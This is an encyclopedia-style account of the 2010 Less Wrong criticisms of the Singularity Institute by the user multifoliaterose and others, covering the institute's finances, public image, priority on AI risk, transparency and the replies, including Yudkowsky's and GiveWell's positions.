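# The 2010 Less Wrong criticisms of the Singularity Institute's public image and transparency

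## The Singularity Institute and Less Wrong in the summer of 2010

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) was a small American charity that worked on the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and essayist, co-founded it in 2000, and it has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. In August 2010, a user called multifoliaterose published four posts about the institute on Less Wrong, a discussion site on rationality that the institute had set up the year before. Multifoliaterose argued that the institute's claims were so hard to believe that they put people off the whole subject, and that it disclosed too little about itself to deserve donations. Yudkowsky and others disputed this. The underlying problem was that donors to any charity of this kind have to judge it by something other than results,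 because nobody may know for decades whether it is succeeding.

### What the institute was for

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a disaster that permanently destroys most of what humanity could have become. Nuclear war and engineered diseases are common examples. Among these risks, SIAI gave priority to artificial intelligence. It predicted on its website that humanity would probably create a powerful AI in the coming decades. It aimed to make sure that such an AI was friendly, prevent harm from unsafe AI and encourage rational thought about the future of the species.

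Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's term for a very powerful AI built so that its goals are good for humanity. He wrote on Less Wrong that August that most possible artificial minds would not be Friendly, and that most intuitive methods for making one Friendly would fail because the intuitions are flawed. He also expected some AIs to think much faster than people and to improve their own design, so there might be no time to correct a mistake. The institute's staff said one of their main research questions was how to build something that can repeatedly rewrite its own source code while keeping a constant goal.

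The case for donating rested on expected value, the sum of an action's possible outcomes with each weighted by its probability. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent every later generation. A gift that cut the chance of extinction by one in a million would save about 7,000 lives in expectation, counting only the roughly seven billion people alive in 2010, and vastly more counting future people. And since hardly anyone worked on the problem, one more donor or volunteer might make a real difference. The institute used this last point in its call for summer volunteers, *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010), which described the work as "the world's most important task" and the number of people tackling it as "frighteningly small".

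One reader of that call asked what justified such confidence and whether the same money might do more good elsewhere. Another replied that nobody could guarantee success, but somebody had to take responsibility for the problem and no one else came close to doing so. That reply is a stronger argument for having such an institute than for thinking this one would do the job well.

### People, money and output

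SIAI was tiny for an organisation with that ambition. When Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed its staff in February 2011, he recorded four full-time employees. Michael Vassar, the president, earned about $60,000 a year and was planning a panel of experts to make sense of muddled research literatures such as nutrition. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 and was turning his online essays into two books on rationality. Anna Salamon was working with Carl Shulman, another researcher, to get the group's ideas into academic publications. The fourth employee was the chief operating officer. The institute also hosted visiting fellows, volunteers whom it flew in, housed and fed for between a week and three months. The fellows' programme cost about $15,000 a month.

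Some of the fellows worked on decision theory and on models of friendliness. Yudkowsky had temporarily set Friendly AI research aside. In August 2010 he told Less Wrong that Vassar was leading the institute, and that he would finish his writing and study mathematics for a year before returning to the research. Donations given that year to make AI safe went mostly to groundwork and recruitment.

ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page that collects the charity's tax filings, lists income of $914,898 and spending of $644,669 for 2010. Donations brought in $756,002 and programmes $158,891. Officers' pay came to $201,200, a little under a third of spending, and the filing lists no other salaries. The institute ended the year with net assets of about $440,000, enough for roughly eight months at that year's rate of spending.

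*SIAI—An Examination* (2011), a Less Wrong user's review of the institute's earlier filings, found that it depended heavily on a few rich supporters, three of whom gave $323,000 between them in 2007. The investor Peter Thiel was the largest donor. The staff roughly estimated that he gave $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 the institute received in the year before Karnofsky's interview. The filings also record the theft in 2009 of $118,803, which the institute was trying to recover through the courts. The reviewer thought the money well spent, noted that Yudkowsky could have earned more as a programmer, and decided to donate. But the filings did not show what the research had achieved, and the review asked for a finer breakdown of programme costs and occasional news of what the research fellows were doing.

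Most outsiders who came across SIAI did so through its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, named after the hypothetical moment when technology produces intelligence greater than human. The 2009 meeting in New York drew more than 800 people at $498 a ticket, according to Forbes' *The Transhumanists* (2009). For 14 and 15 August 2010, the institute booked more than twenty speakers and a San Francisco ballroom that seated 1,100, according to the Lifeboat Foundation (2010). Few of the speakers were there to talk about Friendly AI. In the press release, which Less Wrong carried as *Singularity Summit 2010 on Aug. 14-15 in San Francisco* (2010), Vassar said that year's focus would be neuroscience, bioscience and enhancing human intelligence. The speakers included the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the stage magician and professional sceptic James Randi, and a scientist who studied parrot cognition.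 Karnofsky later remarked to the institute's staff that many impressive people spoke at the Summit but few explicitly endorsed the institute's mission.

The publicity could be startling. Big Think's *Singularity Summit 2010* (2010) led with Vassar's forecast that you and everyone you love would either be "killed by robots" or "live forever". Such a claim probably helps attract an audience, but it also puts off cautious academics.

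The institute produced little scholarly work by comparison. For 2009 the reviewer of the filings listed several talks and five papers, four of which the institute's people had presented at conferences on computing and philosophy. Karnofsky doubted that philosophy papers were relevant and asked why there were no patents or commercial products. The staff answered that they wanted Friendly AI to be built before the unfriendly kind, and that publishing generally useful knowledge about building AI might work against that aim. He was not persuaded, and suggested that they prove their ability in harmless areas such as speech recognition. The staff's answer is coherent, but it gave the institute a principled reason to withhold some of the evidence an outsider would want to see.

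Less Wrong may have been the institute's most successful creation. The site grew around Yudkowsky's "sequences", series of essays on probability, cognitive bias, physics and other subjects, which he completed in 2009. It supplied the institute with fellows and money. In August 2010, one supporter, self-described as only upper middle class, wrote of having covered more than 3 percent of the year's operating costs while thinking it very likely that the institute would fail.

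### Roko's post and XiXiDu's questions

In July 2010 Yudkowsky deleted a post by Roko, a prominent contributor, because he judged the idea in it harmful to discuss. Roko then removed his own posts and left. The remaining members argued about whether the head of a community devoted to open reasoning could ask it to accept such a decision on trust. Defenders said that Yudkowsky had earned that trust on other subjects, and that if he was right, a public explanation would cause the harm he wanted to prevent. Opponents replied that experts are prone to overconfidence just outside their own field. They also thought he was underrating the damage to the study of Friendly AI, since banning an idea made the field look like a joke to the scholars it most needed.

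The damage to the institute's reputation is easier to assess than the merits of the deletion. In the comments on multifoliaterose's first post, *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), a reader who took technological risks seriously called the affair an "extreme PR disaster" and said a newcomer could reasonably conclude that the site was some kind of cult. Another had lowered his estimate of SIAI's chances of success because of it. A third found the thread reassuring because once one person started to criticise, others joined in, which is not how cults behave. These were regular readers who liked the site, so their alarm counts for more than a stranger's would.

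XiXiDu, a user in Germany who said that he already gave money to the institute, posted *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* a few weeks after the deletion. (The surviving text includes light revisions from January 2011, which he said left the conclusions unchanged.) He could follow many of the institute's arguments but had no way to tell whether they were well founded, though he did not say that the institute was wrong. He wrote that its estimates rested on other estimates, with no data that he could find behind any of them, and that in German he would call this a castle in the air. He objected that people were donating considerable sums even though there was no peer review and no third party had examined the reasoning. He also asked why well-informed people such as the economist Robin Hanson or the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky were not visibly alarmed. In the comments, he wrote that if somebody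 told him a particle collider had a 75 percent chance of destroying the world, he would ask how they had arrived at the number and what unconnected experts thought of it.

XiXiDu had picked the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics as an example of shaky foundations. On this interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality. Yudkowsky, who had argued for it at length in the sequences, began his first answer with that example. He wrote that many-worlds was obviously true and far simpler than the argument for supporting SIAI. Anyone who had done the reading and still could not see this, he said, was really asking what to believe about SIAI if they lacked the general intelligence to follow the detailed arguments. If XiXiDu had not done the reading, he should do it and then talk to his clever friends, whom he would find "not remotely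 close to the rationality standards of Less Wrong".

Other users objected almost immediately. One told Yudkowsky that he had chosen to answer XiXiDu's weakest point. The user added that Peter Norvig, an AI researcher with far stronger credentials, thought work on general AI should wait for another couple of decades of progress. Yudkowsky said he first needed to know whether XiXiDu had read the material and found it inadequate, or had not read it.

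He then wrote a longer and better point-by-point reply while preparing for the Summit. On donations, he said that any altruist should multiply the value of what each charity promises by the probability that its claims are true, then give everything to the charity with the highest expected value per additional dollar. He argued that being unsure is no excuse for setting the question aside, because the probability already accounts for the doubt. On the lack of peer review, he said that scientists don't work through very long arguments by outsiders because they gain no prestige from it. For the probabilities themselves, he referred XiXiDu to his published debate with Hanson over how fast an AI could improve itself, and asked other users to find the links.

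XiXiDu responded by asking where the formulas and the variables were. He accepted the rule about donations but wanted the numbers that go into it. He thought an organisation that asked for money on these grounds should not leave its estimates scattered over thousands of posts and comments. A supporter retorted that he just wanted a brochure. This was partly fair, since he had plainly not read everything he was asking about. But a donor with a few evenings to spare and no training in the field does need something like a brochure, with the main claims and the evidence for each in one place, and Yudkowsky's reply did not supply one.

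### GiveWell's burden of proof

GiveWell, which Karnofsky helped to run, recommended charities to donors and published both its reasoning and its own mistakes. It started from a sceptical prior, presuming that a charity would fall short of its promises until the charity provided evidence otherwise. An appealing argument therefore did not count for much by itself.

Karnofsky applied this to SIAI in June 2010, in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). He believed that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and thought it a shame that so many people laughed the subject off, but he did not think SIAI was a strong opportunity for a donor. He explained why in the comments that August. He wrote that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had high confidence in the figures. With SIAI he had no figures, only a story that seemed very unlikely but would have a colossal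 payoff if it were true. Less Wrong calls this problem Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger promises something so vast that no probability you can honestly assign seems small enough to justify saying no. Karnofsky was also bothered that the arguments for existential-risk charities would sound equally good whatever the facts about the world, the project or the people running it. He preferred work with some tangible result in the short or medium term, because such results give people a chance to correct their mistakes.

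This does not quite refute Yudkowsky's rule, since both men would multiply value by probability when they had a probability they trusted. They disagreed about what to do without one. When Karnofsky raised Pascal's Mugging in the 2011 interview, the staff said that others might defend giving to the institute on a minute chance of success, but that they did not. The case for giving therefore depended again on whether SIAI had the right people and a workable plan. On that question, Karnofsky said he would wait for impressive achievements, which the staff called a fair view for an outsider to take.

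The four posts came from multifoliaterose, a graduate student in pure mathematics who shared much of GiveWell's outlook, gave to the charities it recommended and cared about existential risk. The first post went up on 15 August, the second day of the Summit, and some readers held the timing against it.

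## The four posts of August 2010

The other three posts followed on 17, 19 and 21 August. LessWrong's *2010 Articles* lists several earlier posts by Multifoliaterose from that summer, including *Against Cryonics & For Cost-Effective Charity*. In *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, written that October, Multifoliaterose described the four posts as "raising concerns about the fruitfulness of SIAI's approach to reducing existential risk". The concerns were of different kinds, since an institute could sound odd to outsiders and still have its priorities right.

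### The cost of not being believed

The author shared one of the institute's goals, which was to get more people to think seriously about existential risk. Talking about it is the obvious way to do that, but it only works if listeners believe the speaker. The argument of *Existential Risk and Public Relations* runs roughly as follows:

1. When people hear a claim they find incredible, they think less of the speaker and of whatever else the speaker supports.
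2. Yudkowsky had made claims that many capable people found incredible, and they knew that he campaigned to reduce existential risk.
3. These people therefore became less willing to think about existential risk than they were before they heard of him.
4. The fewer people think about the risk, the greater it is.
5. So his claims had increased existential risk, whether or not they were true.

The author supported the first premise with a metaphor from Yvain, another Less Wrong writer, in which the brain keeps a running score for everything, much like the site's voting system. A witty remark from Richard Dawkins adds a few points to atheism's score, and by the same logic a wild remark from Yudkowsky takes a few away from existential risk's. The author thought the penalty was heavier when listeners suspected the speaker of seeking status, and that it could spread to people who had never heard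 the remark, because they would not want to be associated with a disreputable subject.

The evidence for the second and third premises came from personal experience. The author had met many clever people in graduate school, and most of those who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find his claims credible. This is useful evidence, but it covers only one social circle and can't show how much these people would have thought about human extinction if they had never come across him.

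The main example was Yudkowsky's remark about what would happen if a meteorite hit him. He said Vassar would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety". Marcello Herreshoff, who also worked on Friendly AI, would have to spot another Yudkowsky who could carry on the work. At the time, Yudkowsky knew of nobody else who could. The author wrote that listeners could easily take this to mean that Yudkowsky's work was worth more to humanity than almost anybody else's. The author argued that because listeners could not check such a claim, they would disbelieve it even if it was true.

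The author then concluded that donating to the institute made existential risk worse on balance. The five steps above don't establish this, because the harm would also have to outweigh any good the institute did, and extra money would have to lead to more such remarks or a larger audience for them. Carl Shulman thought the institute had done some damage but that its overall effect on interest in existential risk was positive. The author accepted that reasonable people could disagree about this.

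A hypothetical example shows how much the net effect depends on numbers that nobody had collected. Suppose 1,000 capable people come across the institute, each with a 2 percent chance of ever doing useful work on existential risk. Thirty are so impressed that their chance rises to 22 percent, which adds six useful people in expectation (30 × 0.20). Another 400 are put off and their chance falls to 1 percent, which subtracts four (400 × 0.01), for a net gain of two. If the institute puts off 700 instead, it loses seven, for a net loss of one. The gains and losses are equal if it puts off 600.

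On these made-up figures, the institute could repel twenty people for every one it attracted before it did net harm, because most of those who walked away were never likely to help. It could repel fewer if their starting chance of helping were higher, or if the effect on people who only heard the gossip were large. In the comments on *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, one reader said Yudkowsky's essays on rationality had drawn them to the subject. The post's author knew others like that, but replied that Yudkowsky's outlandish claims repelled people on average. But an average has to account for how much each person's help is worth, as well as how many people were attracted and repelled.

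The author advised donors to withhold donations and tell the institute that they would resume giving once it required its staff to be much more careful about making claims that people would not believe. The author considered this better than donating even if Shulman was right. It makes sense as a bargaining position if enough donors adopt it, but one small donor acting alone mostly reduces the institute's budget. The author had already raised the matter privately with Vassar, and understood him to think that anyone put off by such remarks was too irrational to be worth recruiting. The author acknowledged that this might be a misunderstanding and asked Vassar to state his view publicly.

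### Whether AI deserved to come first

*Other Existential Risks*, posted on 17 August, examined whether the institute had good grounds for its priorities. It attributed two claims to SIAI, which *The Importance of Self-Doubt* (2010) repeated two days later. The first was that an organisation with SIAI's resources could best prevent an existential catastrophe by pursuing the aims on SIAI's website. The second was that donating to SIAI was the most cost-effective way to reduce existential risk. The author had inferred both claims from the mission statement and Yudkowsky's writing, and asked the institute to confirm or correct them. The 17 August post dealt only with the priority given to AI.

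Calling AI the best target implies a comparison with the alternatives, and there were many. A 2008 conference had featured lectures on a range of possible global catastrophes, several of them unconnected with future technology. A proper comparison needs estimates of what work on AI would achieve and what the same effort would achieve elsewhere. The author knew of no such estimates from the institute and concluded that the institute had not substantiated its claim.

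Supporters had given other reasons for putting AI first, which the author labelled A to E and answered in turn.

Argument A was that superhuman AI might arrive soon. Yudkowsky had said that it would take one to ten decades, "probably on the lower side of that". The author conceded that if Yudkowsky was right, AI should take priority. But when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson challenged Yudkowsky about the timing in a recorded conversation, the author found his answers offhand, and knew of no detailed case from anyone else at the institute. Much of the disagreement depends on this point, because the author's answers to the next two arguments also rely on the possibility that powerful AI was a long way off.

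Argument B was that a Friendly AI would greatly reduce every other danger. The author agreed, but replied that humanity might have to survive those dangers for a long time before such an AI existed.

Vladimir_Nesov, a regular contributor, put forward a version of argument C, which held that humanity must eventually build a Friendly AI to survive in the long run, so people might as well work on it now. The author respected this position but thought it took too much effort away from disasters that people could prevent in the near term. Nesov thought the benefits outweighed that loss. The author gave no figures to support the opposite judgement.

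Argument D was that risks from advanced technology received less than their share of attention, so extra effort on them would achieve more. The author had the impression that all existential risks received very little attention. But a problem may be neglected because people know that nothing can be done about it. This is also a fair objection to the institute's call for volunteers, which had stressed how few people were working on AI, because scarcity makes another volunteer more valuable only if the work can succeed.

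Argument E was that a nuclear war or a shortage of resources would probably leave survivors and was therefore not an existential risk. The author replied that anything that permanently prevents humanity from reaching a far better future is an existential risk. This is correct under the usual definition, but it leaves open how likely a nuclear war is to do such permanent damage.

None of these answers shows that AI should have come second, and the author did not say that it should. The author thought nobody yet knew enough to rank the risks and the best course was probably to gather more information about all of them, but added that this might be totally wrong. The institute could credibly say that AI deserved priority, as long as it did not claim to be sure. Sounding too sure would also drive people away, as the first post had argued.

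The author also objected to Yudkowsky's reply to XiXiDu, which compared his critics' friends unfavourably with Less Wrong. The author took this to mean that people should believe the institute because its members were very clever, and answered with the case of Alexander Grothendieck, one of the greatest mathematicians of the twentieth century. In 1970 Grothendieck left his research institute and founded an ecological group because he considered the survival of the species more urgent than mathematics. He was ineffective at politics, and a colleague recalled having to explain to him what a runoff election was. His case shows that brilliance in one field does not guarantee good judgement about saving the world.

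The author added that if authority did count, Yudkowsky would have less of it than the mathematician Mikhail Gromov, whose achievements the author thought far greater. Gromov was worried that the Earth would run out of basic resources in about fifty years. The author took Gromov more seriously by default, but acknowledged that Gromov had not substantiated his claims either and that the discussion should rest on evidence.

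### Self-doubt and self-importance

*The Importance of Self-Doubt*, posted on 19 August, begins with an essay in which Yudkowsky urged readers to overcome their faults instead of merely admitting them. "Take no pride in your confession that you too are biased", he wrote, because people who are proud of a weakness may not want to lose it. The author saw some sense in this and agreed that people can be too humble as well as too confident. For years the author had given other people's hasty opinions too much weight, assuming that anyone who sounded sure had thought carefully.

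But the author disagreed about pride. The author argued that people do what makes them feel good, and by default fit new information into a story that flatters them. Because admitting a mistake hurts, they will dismiss or play down evidence that they were wrong unless something makes up for the hurt. The author concluded that they should take pride in being people who doubt themselves, so that an unwelcome fact brings some satisfaction along with the pain.

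Yudkowsky wanted people to rejoice when they had corrected a fault, and the author wanted them to feel proud at the earlier step of noticing it. These views are compatible. The author cited no evidence that pride in self-doubt makes people more accurate, and such pride could just as easily become another way of feeling superior. The author called it the only possible protection against self-serving stories, but two days later also recommended letting outsiders check as a protection.

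The author then applied the argument to Yudkowsky, who the author thought greatly overrated his own importance. JRMayne, a commenter on the first post, had understood Yudkowsky to be claiming that he was the most important person in human history. JRMayne thought this belief was so badly mistaken that it made the institute much less likely to achieve anything. JRMayne would not donate even if Yudkowsky stopped saying such things, because he would apparently still believe them. Yudkowsky replied to the comment without disputing this reading of his views. The author invited him to disown it, received no answer and took his silence as further confirmation.

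Silence in a comment thread is weak evidence, and the meteorite remark falls well short of the belief that JRMayne described. Someone can think nobody else is ready to take over their job without thinking they matter more than anyone who has ever lived. After another user, Airedale, pointed to *The Level Above Mine*, an essay in which Yudkowsky had expressed doubts about his abilities, the author softened the charge but still wanted an explicit disclaimer. The author wrote that nobody could have good reason to hold such a belief about themselves without first doing something that visibly and decisively changed humanity's fate.

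JRMayne's comment also points to a weakness in the first post's proposed remedy. If staff merely phrased their claims more modestly, the institute would make a better impression, but donors would know less about its judgement. The post's author admitted not knowing whether the problem was one of public relations or something deeper. Most of the author's acquaintances outside Less Wrong who had heard of Yudkowsky assumed it was deeper. To them, the institute could look as if it had chosen its beliefs to make its founder important rather than to reduce existential risk.

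### The case for openness

The author had planned to write more, but found criticising the institute exhausting and cut the series short. The last post, *Transparency and Accountability*, appeared on 21 August. Transparency here means publishing enough about plans, spending, results and errors for outsiders to judge an organisation, and accountability means that their judgement has consequences.

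The author started from Robin Hanson's view that people often pursue goals different from the ones they profess. In business, customers limit the damage by refusing to pay for what they don't want. Charities lack this check, as Roko had written in a passage the author quoted, because no market rewards them for the good they do. In private correspondence about choosing a career, Karnofsky had written that his biggest reason for avoiding jobs with low accountability was that people should not trust themselves too much. He thought that everyone, however altruistic, responds to incentives and feedback, and at GiveWell he had taken steps to make sure he would face consequences if he performed badly. The physicist Richard Feynman had warned that the easiest person to fool is yourself. The author inferred that a charity that has to convince outsiders is less likely to deceive itself.

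The author's other main source was Dario Amodei's *My donation for 2009*, a guest post that GiveWell published on its blog in June 2010. Amodei, then a graduate student in physics at Princeton, explained how he had chosen between two health charities for a $10,000 donation. VillageReach improved the delivery of childhood vaccines, while Stop TB gave governments funds for treating tuberculosis. By his own values, Stop TB was two to three times more cost-effective. But he thought it best to regard complex undertakings "as going wrong by default", especially in charity, where the people receiving help have no direct way of telling donors whether it works. He could follow VillageReach's work from vaccine delivery to measured vaccination rates. Stop TB worked through layers of government that he could not examine in detail, and he remained very suspicious of its results.

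The author interpreted this as a rule that donors should assume the worst about charities that are not transparent, but Amodei did not go that far. After weighing Stop TB's lack of transparency against its lower cost, he was about equally inclined to support either charity, with perhaps a small edge to VillageReach. He was finally persuaded by the example his gift would set for other charities. Had he assumed the worst about Stop TB, the choice would not have been so close. His reasoning supports marking an opaque charity down, in this case by a factor of about two or three, a much milder penalty than the author wanted for SIAI.

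His method is also hard to apply to SIAI, because nobody in 2010 could measure whether a project in decision theory had made a future AI any safer, the way an outsider can count vaccines. Donors could at least ask SIAI, as he had asked about VillageReach, whether it had a clear plan for spending additional money.

The author judged that SIAI was not very transparent or accountable, and advised donors to use a donor-advised fund instead, which holds money already committed to charity until the donor recommends where it should go. The money could stay there until an existential-risk organisation met the author's standards. An earlier version of the post had recommended VillageReach and Stop TB over SIAI, but the author removed those references as irrelevant because he had always believed that existential risk ultimately mattered more than aid to poor countries. Waiting carries its own risk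 if the danger is close, and the plan depends on a better organisation appearing.

The author asked readers to write to GiveWell and say that they wanted it to evaluate existential-risk charities. They could show that they were serious by giving to the charities it already recommended. The author suggested that SIAI start by publishing a "Mistakes" page like the one on GiveWell's website. GiveWell also rewarded candour in others by giving a one-star rating to charities that shared honest evidence of failure. Apart from the "Mistakes" page, the author did not specify what SIAI would have to publish to count as transparent.

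### What the author asked the institute to do

Across the four posts, the author asked the institute and its staff to:

- take much more care to avoid claims that people find incredible;
- clarify, through Vassar, what it thought about the people whom such claims put off;
- set out its fundamental claims in detail, and confirm or qualify the two that the author attributed to it;
- publish any quantitative comparison it had made between work on AI and work on other existential risks, and avoid sounding overconfident that AI came first;
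- have Yudkowsky state publicly that he did not consider himself the most important person in history, if JRMayne had misunderstood him;
- become more transparent and accountable, beginning with a "Mistakes" page.

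## The replies and the author's list of mistakes, August to October 2010

The institute's staff were busy with the Summit and then with an academic workshop, so other Less Wrong readers wrote most of the early replies. One remarked that attacking the institute's public relations in the week of its biggest publicity effort was either very ironic or very Machiavellian. Few denied that the institute had an image problem, but they disagreed about what caused it and whether the author's remedy was honest.

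### Tact, honesty and the institute's image

The reader who had called the deletion of Roko's post a public relations disaster thought that *Existential Risk and Public Relations* had, if anything, understated its main point, though this reader did not fully endorse any of its specific complaints. Another knew several very clever people who read Yudkowsky on AI purely as entertainment. Even a donor and former visiting fellow doubted that anyone at SIAI would deny the problem. (This was almost certainly Airedale, since the comment cites the essay that the author credited Airedale with pointing out.)

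One sceptic had never seen anybody react badly to Yudkowsky in person, and added that the video with the meteorite remark had only 500 views, probably most of them from sympathisers. The author conceded this but said Yudkowsky had made milder remarks of the same kind to larger audiences. The sceptic's better objection was that the ridicule they had seen online was about Yudkowsky's lack of a doctorate or the ideas themselves, such as superhuman AI or freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. A more modest tone would not help with either. The author's acquaintances had met the strange ideas and the strange speaker together, so one can't tell from their reactions which of the two put them off.

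Other readers suggested causes that had little to do with Yudkowsky's manner. One thought SIAI did itself more harm by responding haphazardly to people who answered its appeals. The author had written a long email to Anna Salamon the previous December about the visiting fellowships and received no reply. Another reader's first message had ended up in a spam filter, but that reader later visited for two weeks and highly recommended doing so.

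Vladimir Nesov began the dispute about honesty by arguing that you are as confident as you happen to be, and that changing how confident you appear is in effect lying. The author replied that October, in *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, that a speaker can give the reasons before the conclusion, which sounds less confident than starting with the conclusion but misrepresents nothing. This works well in an essay, where the writer controls the order, but helps less when somebody asks a direct question.

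A commenter on the first post had raised that case, asking what Yudkowsky was supposed to say when, because he was seeking donations, somebody inevitably asked whether he thought SIAI's work was worth more to humanity than what everybody else was doing. The author replied that organisations normally disclose some things only when asked, and that the best place for the next donation need not be the most valuable work in the world. The author thought that some politicians did more expected good than any existential risk researcher, but that the field still had the greatest need for money. On that view, Yudkowsky could have honestly asked for donations without ranking himself against anyone. But if he did believe the stronger claim and somebody pressed him on it, he would still have to either admit it or evade the question.

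Yudkowsky's candour also had admirers. One viewer of his recorded conversations used to wince when an awkward question came up, expecting him to waffle, but came to look forward to those moments because he answered directly and sounded reasonable. The institute might have lost supporters like this one if it had followed the author's advice.

JRMayne complained that the problem was what Yudkowsky believed, not that he said it. This makes Nesov's position look stronger, because donors are better off hearing the beliefs if they are mistaken. Another commenter agreed that SIAI had a public relations problem but blamed it on too little evidence and too little contact with professional science. People who study epidemics have to pass peer review and win government grants, which improves their public image.

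Supporters pointed to the academics who spoke at the Summit, the papers on the institute's website and the fact that Less Wrong was a joint project with the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. Others replied that most of the papers were technical reports that no journal had accepted. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford centre's director, told a commenter who asked that the two organisations had no formal relationship. The criticism was largely right that August, though SIAI was already trying to address it and listed some 13 academic papers in various stages of development.

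Michael Vassar's reported view, that people so easily put off were not worth recruiting, also had defenders. One commenter preferred a few really good rationalists to many mediocre ones who would say "oh, cool" and do nothing, but still wanted the ideas to spread widely, because a larger audience contains more of the best people. A critic of Vassar replied that most people are not very rational, including many with a great deal of money. If those people gave another hundred million dollars to reducing existential risk, it would do some good even if much of it went to the less likely dangers. Others mentioned officials, investors and students choosing careers. The author added that most people of similar intelligence were far less open to strange ideas, and that this did not make them useless as researchers. If Vassar really held that view, his approach would have selected people for their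 openness to odd claims rather than their ability to do the work.

Carl Shulman's more favourable judgement of SIAI's overall effect remained untested. A reader noticed that the author's first post had reached the first page of Google's results for "existential risk", so a complaint about the subject's image was now among the first things a newcomer might read about it. The author was perplexed but still thought the benefits of posting outweighed the drawbacks.

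### Whether anyone may believe they are saving the world

*The Importance of Self-Doubt* gave a rule about who could reasonably think themselves the most important person in history. Yudkowsky objected to the rule and asked whether it meant that nobody was ever allowed to believe they were saving the world.

He then tried to show that the principle led to an absurd conclusion. He thought that Friendly AI depended on a reflective decision theory, meaning a theory of rational choice for an agent that can modify itself, and that almost nobody was working on one. If he was right, anyone who did work on it would have grounds for thinking their own work extremely important, which the author's principle forbids. To obey the principle, they would have to conclude that the theory was not critical, and they would be drawing that conclusion about AI entirely from a rule about personal psychology. If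 the situation was ridiculous, he wrote, "blame the world, not me".

This refutes the principle as the author had worded it. Another user, khafra, offered a weaker version that avoids the objection. He argued that most people who think they are among the most important in the world, without having done anything obvious to change it, are wrong. Learning that somebody belongs to this group should therefore lower the probability that they are right by a large factor, and the evidence about AI has to be strong enough to make up for it. The author endorsed khafra's reading and complained that Yudkowsky had not dealt with it. Yudkowsky's omission was partly excusable, because the author's original sentence left no room for exceptions.

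A commenter who was also trying to contribute to Friendly AI answered the charge of grandiosity with a nine-step argument. The commenter's premises were that the world is in danger, that saving it matters more than most other things people can do, that a Friendly AI is possible and would help, and that most people's work does nothing towards saving the world. If so, anybody whose work contributes to a Friendly AI is doing something more important than most people are, and is rational to think so. The only premise about the person is that their work contributes, and the conclusion holds even if the contribution is small and the person is unsure of it. The commenter thought that Yudkowsky was overconfident about his technical contribution, but that this had little to do with how important the work was.

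The author agreed with almost all of this, and accepted that someone working on Friendly AI could credibly claim to do more expected good than 99.99 percent of the population, but not that Yudkowsky could credibly claim to do more than anybody who had ever lived. That distinction is fair, since the nine steps only compare the person with most other people. JRMayne objected that the belief at issue was stronger, namely that nobody else could do this work and that no other project was likely to save the world. Other commenters doubted the premise about most people's work. One had begun studying a relevant problem about copied minds as a philosophical puzzle, and thought many people might be contributing to Friendly AI without meaning to.

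Another user relayed Shulman's related point that if the problem was as important as Yudkowsky believed, other people would probably take it up as it became more urgent. Yudkowsky could therefore be doing very important work without being irreplaceable. A commenter, apparently Airedale, similarly offered a milder reading of the meteorite remark. Few people could do the research, and fewer still also wanted to make it their life's work, so Yudkowsky might have been describing a shortage of volunteers more than his own genius.

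Yudkowsky never gave the plain disclaimer that the author wanted. He said that success was not assured, and that he concentrated on the technical problem and did not worry about how important it made him. He came closest when he wrote, "I also disclaim that I do not believe myself to be the protagonist", and added that the world is not a story and has no plot. Another user pointed out that to disclaim something is to deny it, so he had literally claimed to be the protagonist, though he obviously meant the opposite.

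### The one-in-a-billion estimate

During the same discussion, the author told Yudkowsky that the probability of his "succeeding in playing a critical role" on his Friendly AI project was less than one in a billion (10^-9). Yudkowsky said he wished the laws of argument let him declare that his critic had blown up and go home. Others found it odd that someone would complain of overconfidence and then give such a number.

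One reply tried to show that the figure was impossible by breaking it into two parts. The commenter personally put the probability of an artificial general intelligence (an AI with broad, humanlike abilities) in the not-too-distant future at 0.8, but was willing to go as low as 10^-2 for the sake of argument. Then suppose that there are ten critical places on the project and that chance decides which of N equally qualified candidates fill them. Yudkowsky's probability is:

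10^-2 × 10/N

For this to equal 10^-9, there must be 10^8 (a hundred million) candidates, N. The commenter counted about 3.3 million people in all computing and mathematical occupations, perhaps one in a hundred of whom had heard of Friendly AI.

The author replied that researchers' productivity in pure mathematics varies by many orders of magnitude and that the same is probably true of Friendly AI, so nobody should treat the candidates as interchangeable. The author suspected that SIAI's researchers were not near the top, because the most talented people are very rare and few of them were thinking about the problem yet. The author also replied that the calculation assumed somebody would build a Friendly AI before an unfriendly one.

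The second answer exposes a real gap, and filling it makes the author's number easier to reach. If all 3.3 million people are equally likely candidates, Yudkowsky's chance is about 3 × 10^-8. Multiplying that by a 3 percent chance that Friendly AI comes first gives about 10^-9. But this calculation gives Yudkowsky, who worked on the problem full time, no better chance than a randomly chosen programmer, and it also uses the very low figure for AI arriving at all. If only the 33,000 or so people who had heard of Friendly AI are candidates, the same calculation gives about 10^-7.

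If the places go to the ablest people, variation in talent raises Yudkowsky's chance if he is one of them and lowers it if he isn't. The author therefore had to be nearly certain that he wasn't. The author argued this partly on the grounds that outsiders rarely make breakthroughs, and could name only two people, Kurt Heegner and Martin Demaine, who had produced something memorable in pure mathematics in about seventy years without a doctorate in a related field. A critic answered that in software, people without doctorates had achieved more than people with them. The author also compared the project to an institute founded in the 1800s to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, whose staff would have had very little chance of playing a decisive part in the eventual proof.

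The most damaging objection came from a commenter whose own rough estimate was at least one in 10,000. If you are 90 percent sure of a model that gives one in a billion, but allow a 10 percent chance that the one-in-10,000 model is right, your overall estimate is about one in 100,000, nearly all of it from the less extreme model. To stay near one in a billion, you would have to give the less extreme model a weight of about one in 100,000 or less. Nobody in 2010 knew enough about the future of AI to be that sure of a model, and the author's arguments do not come close to justifying such confidence.

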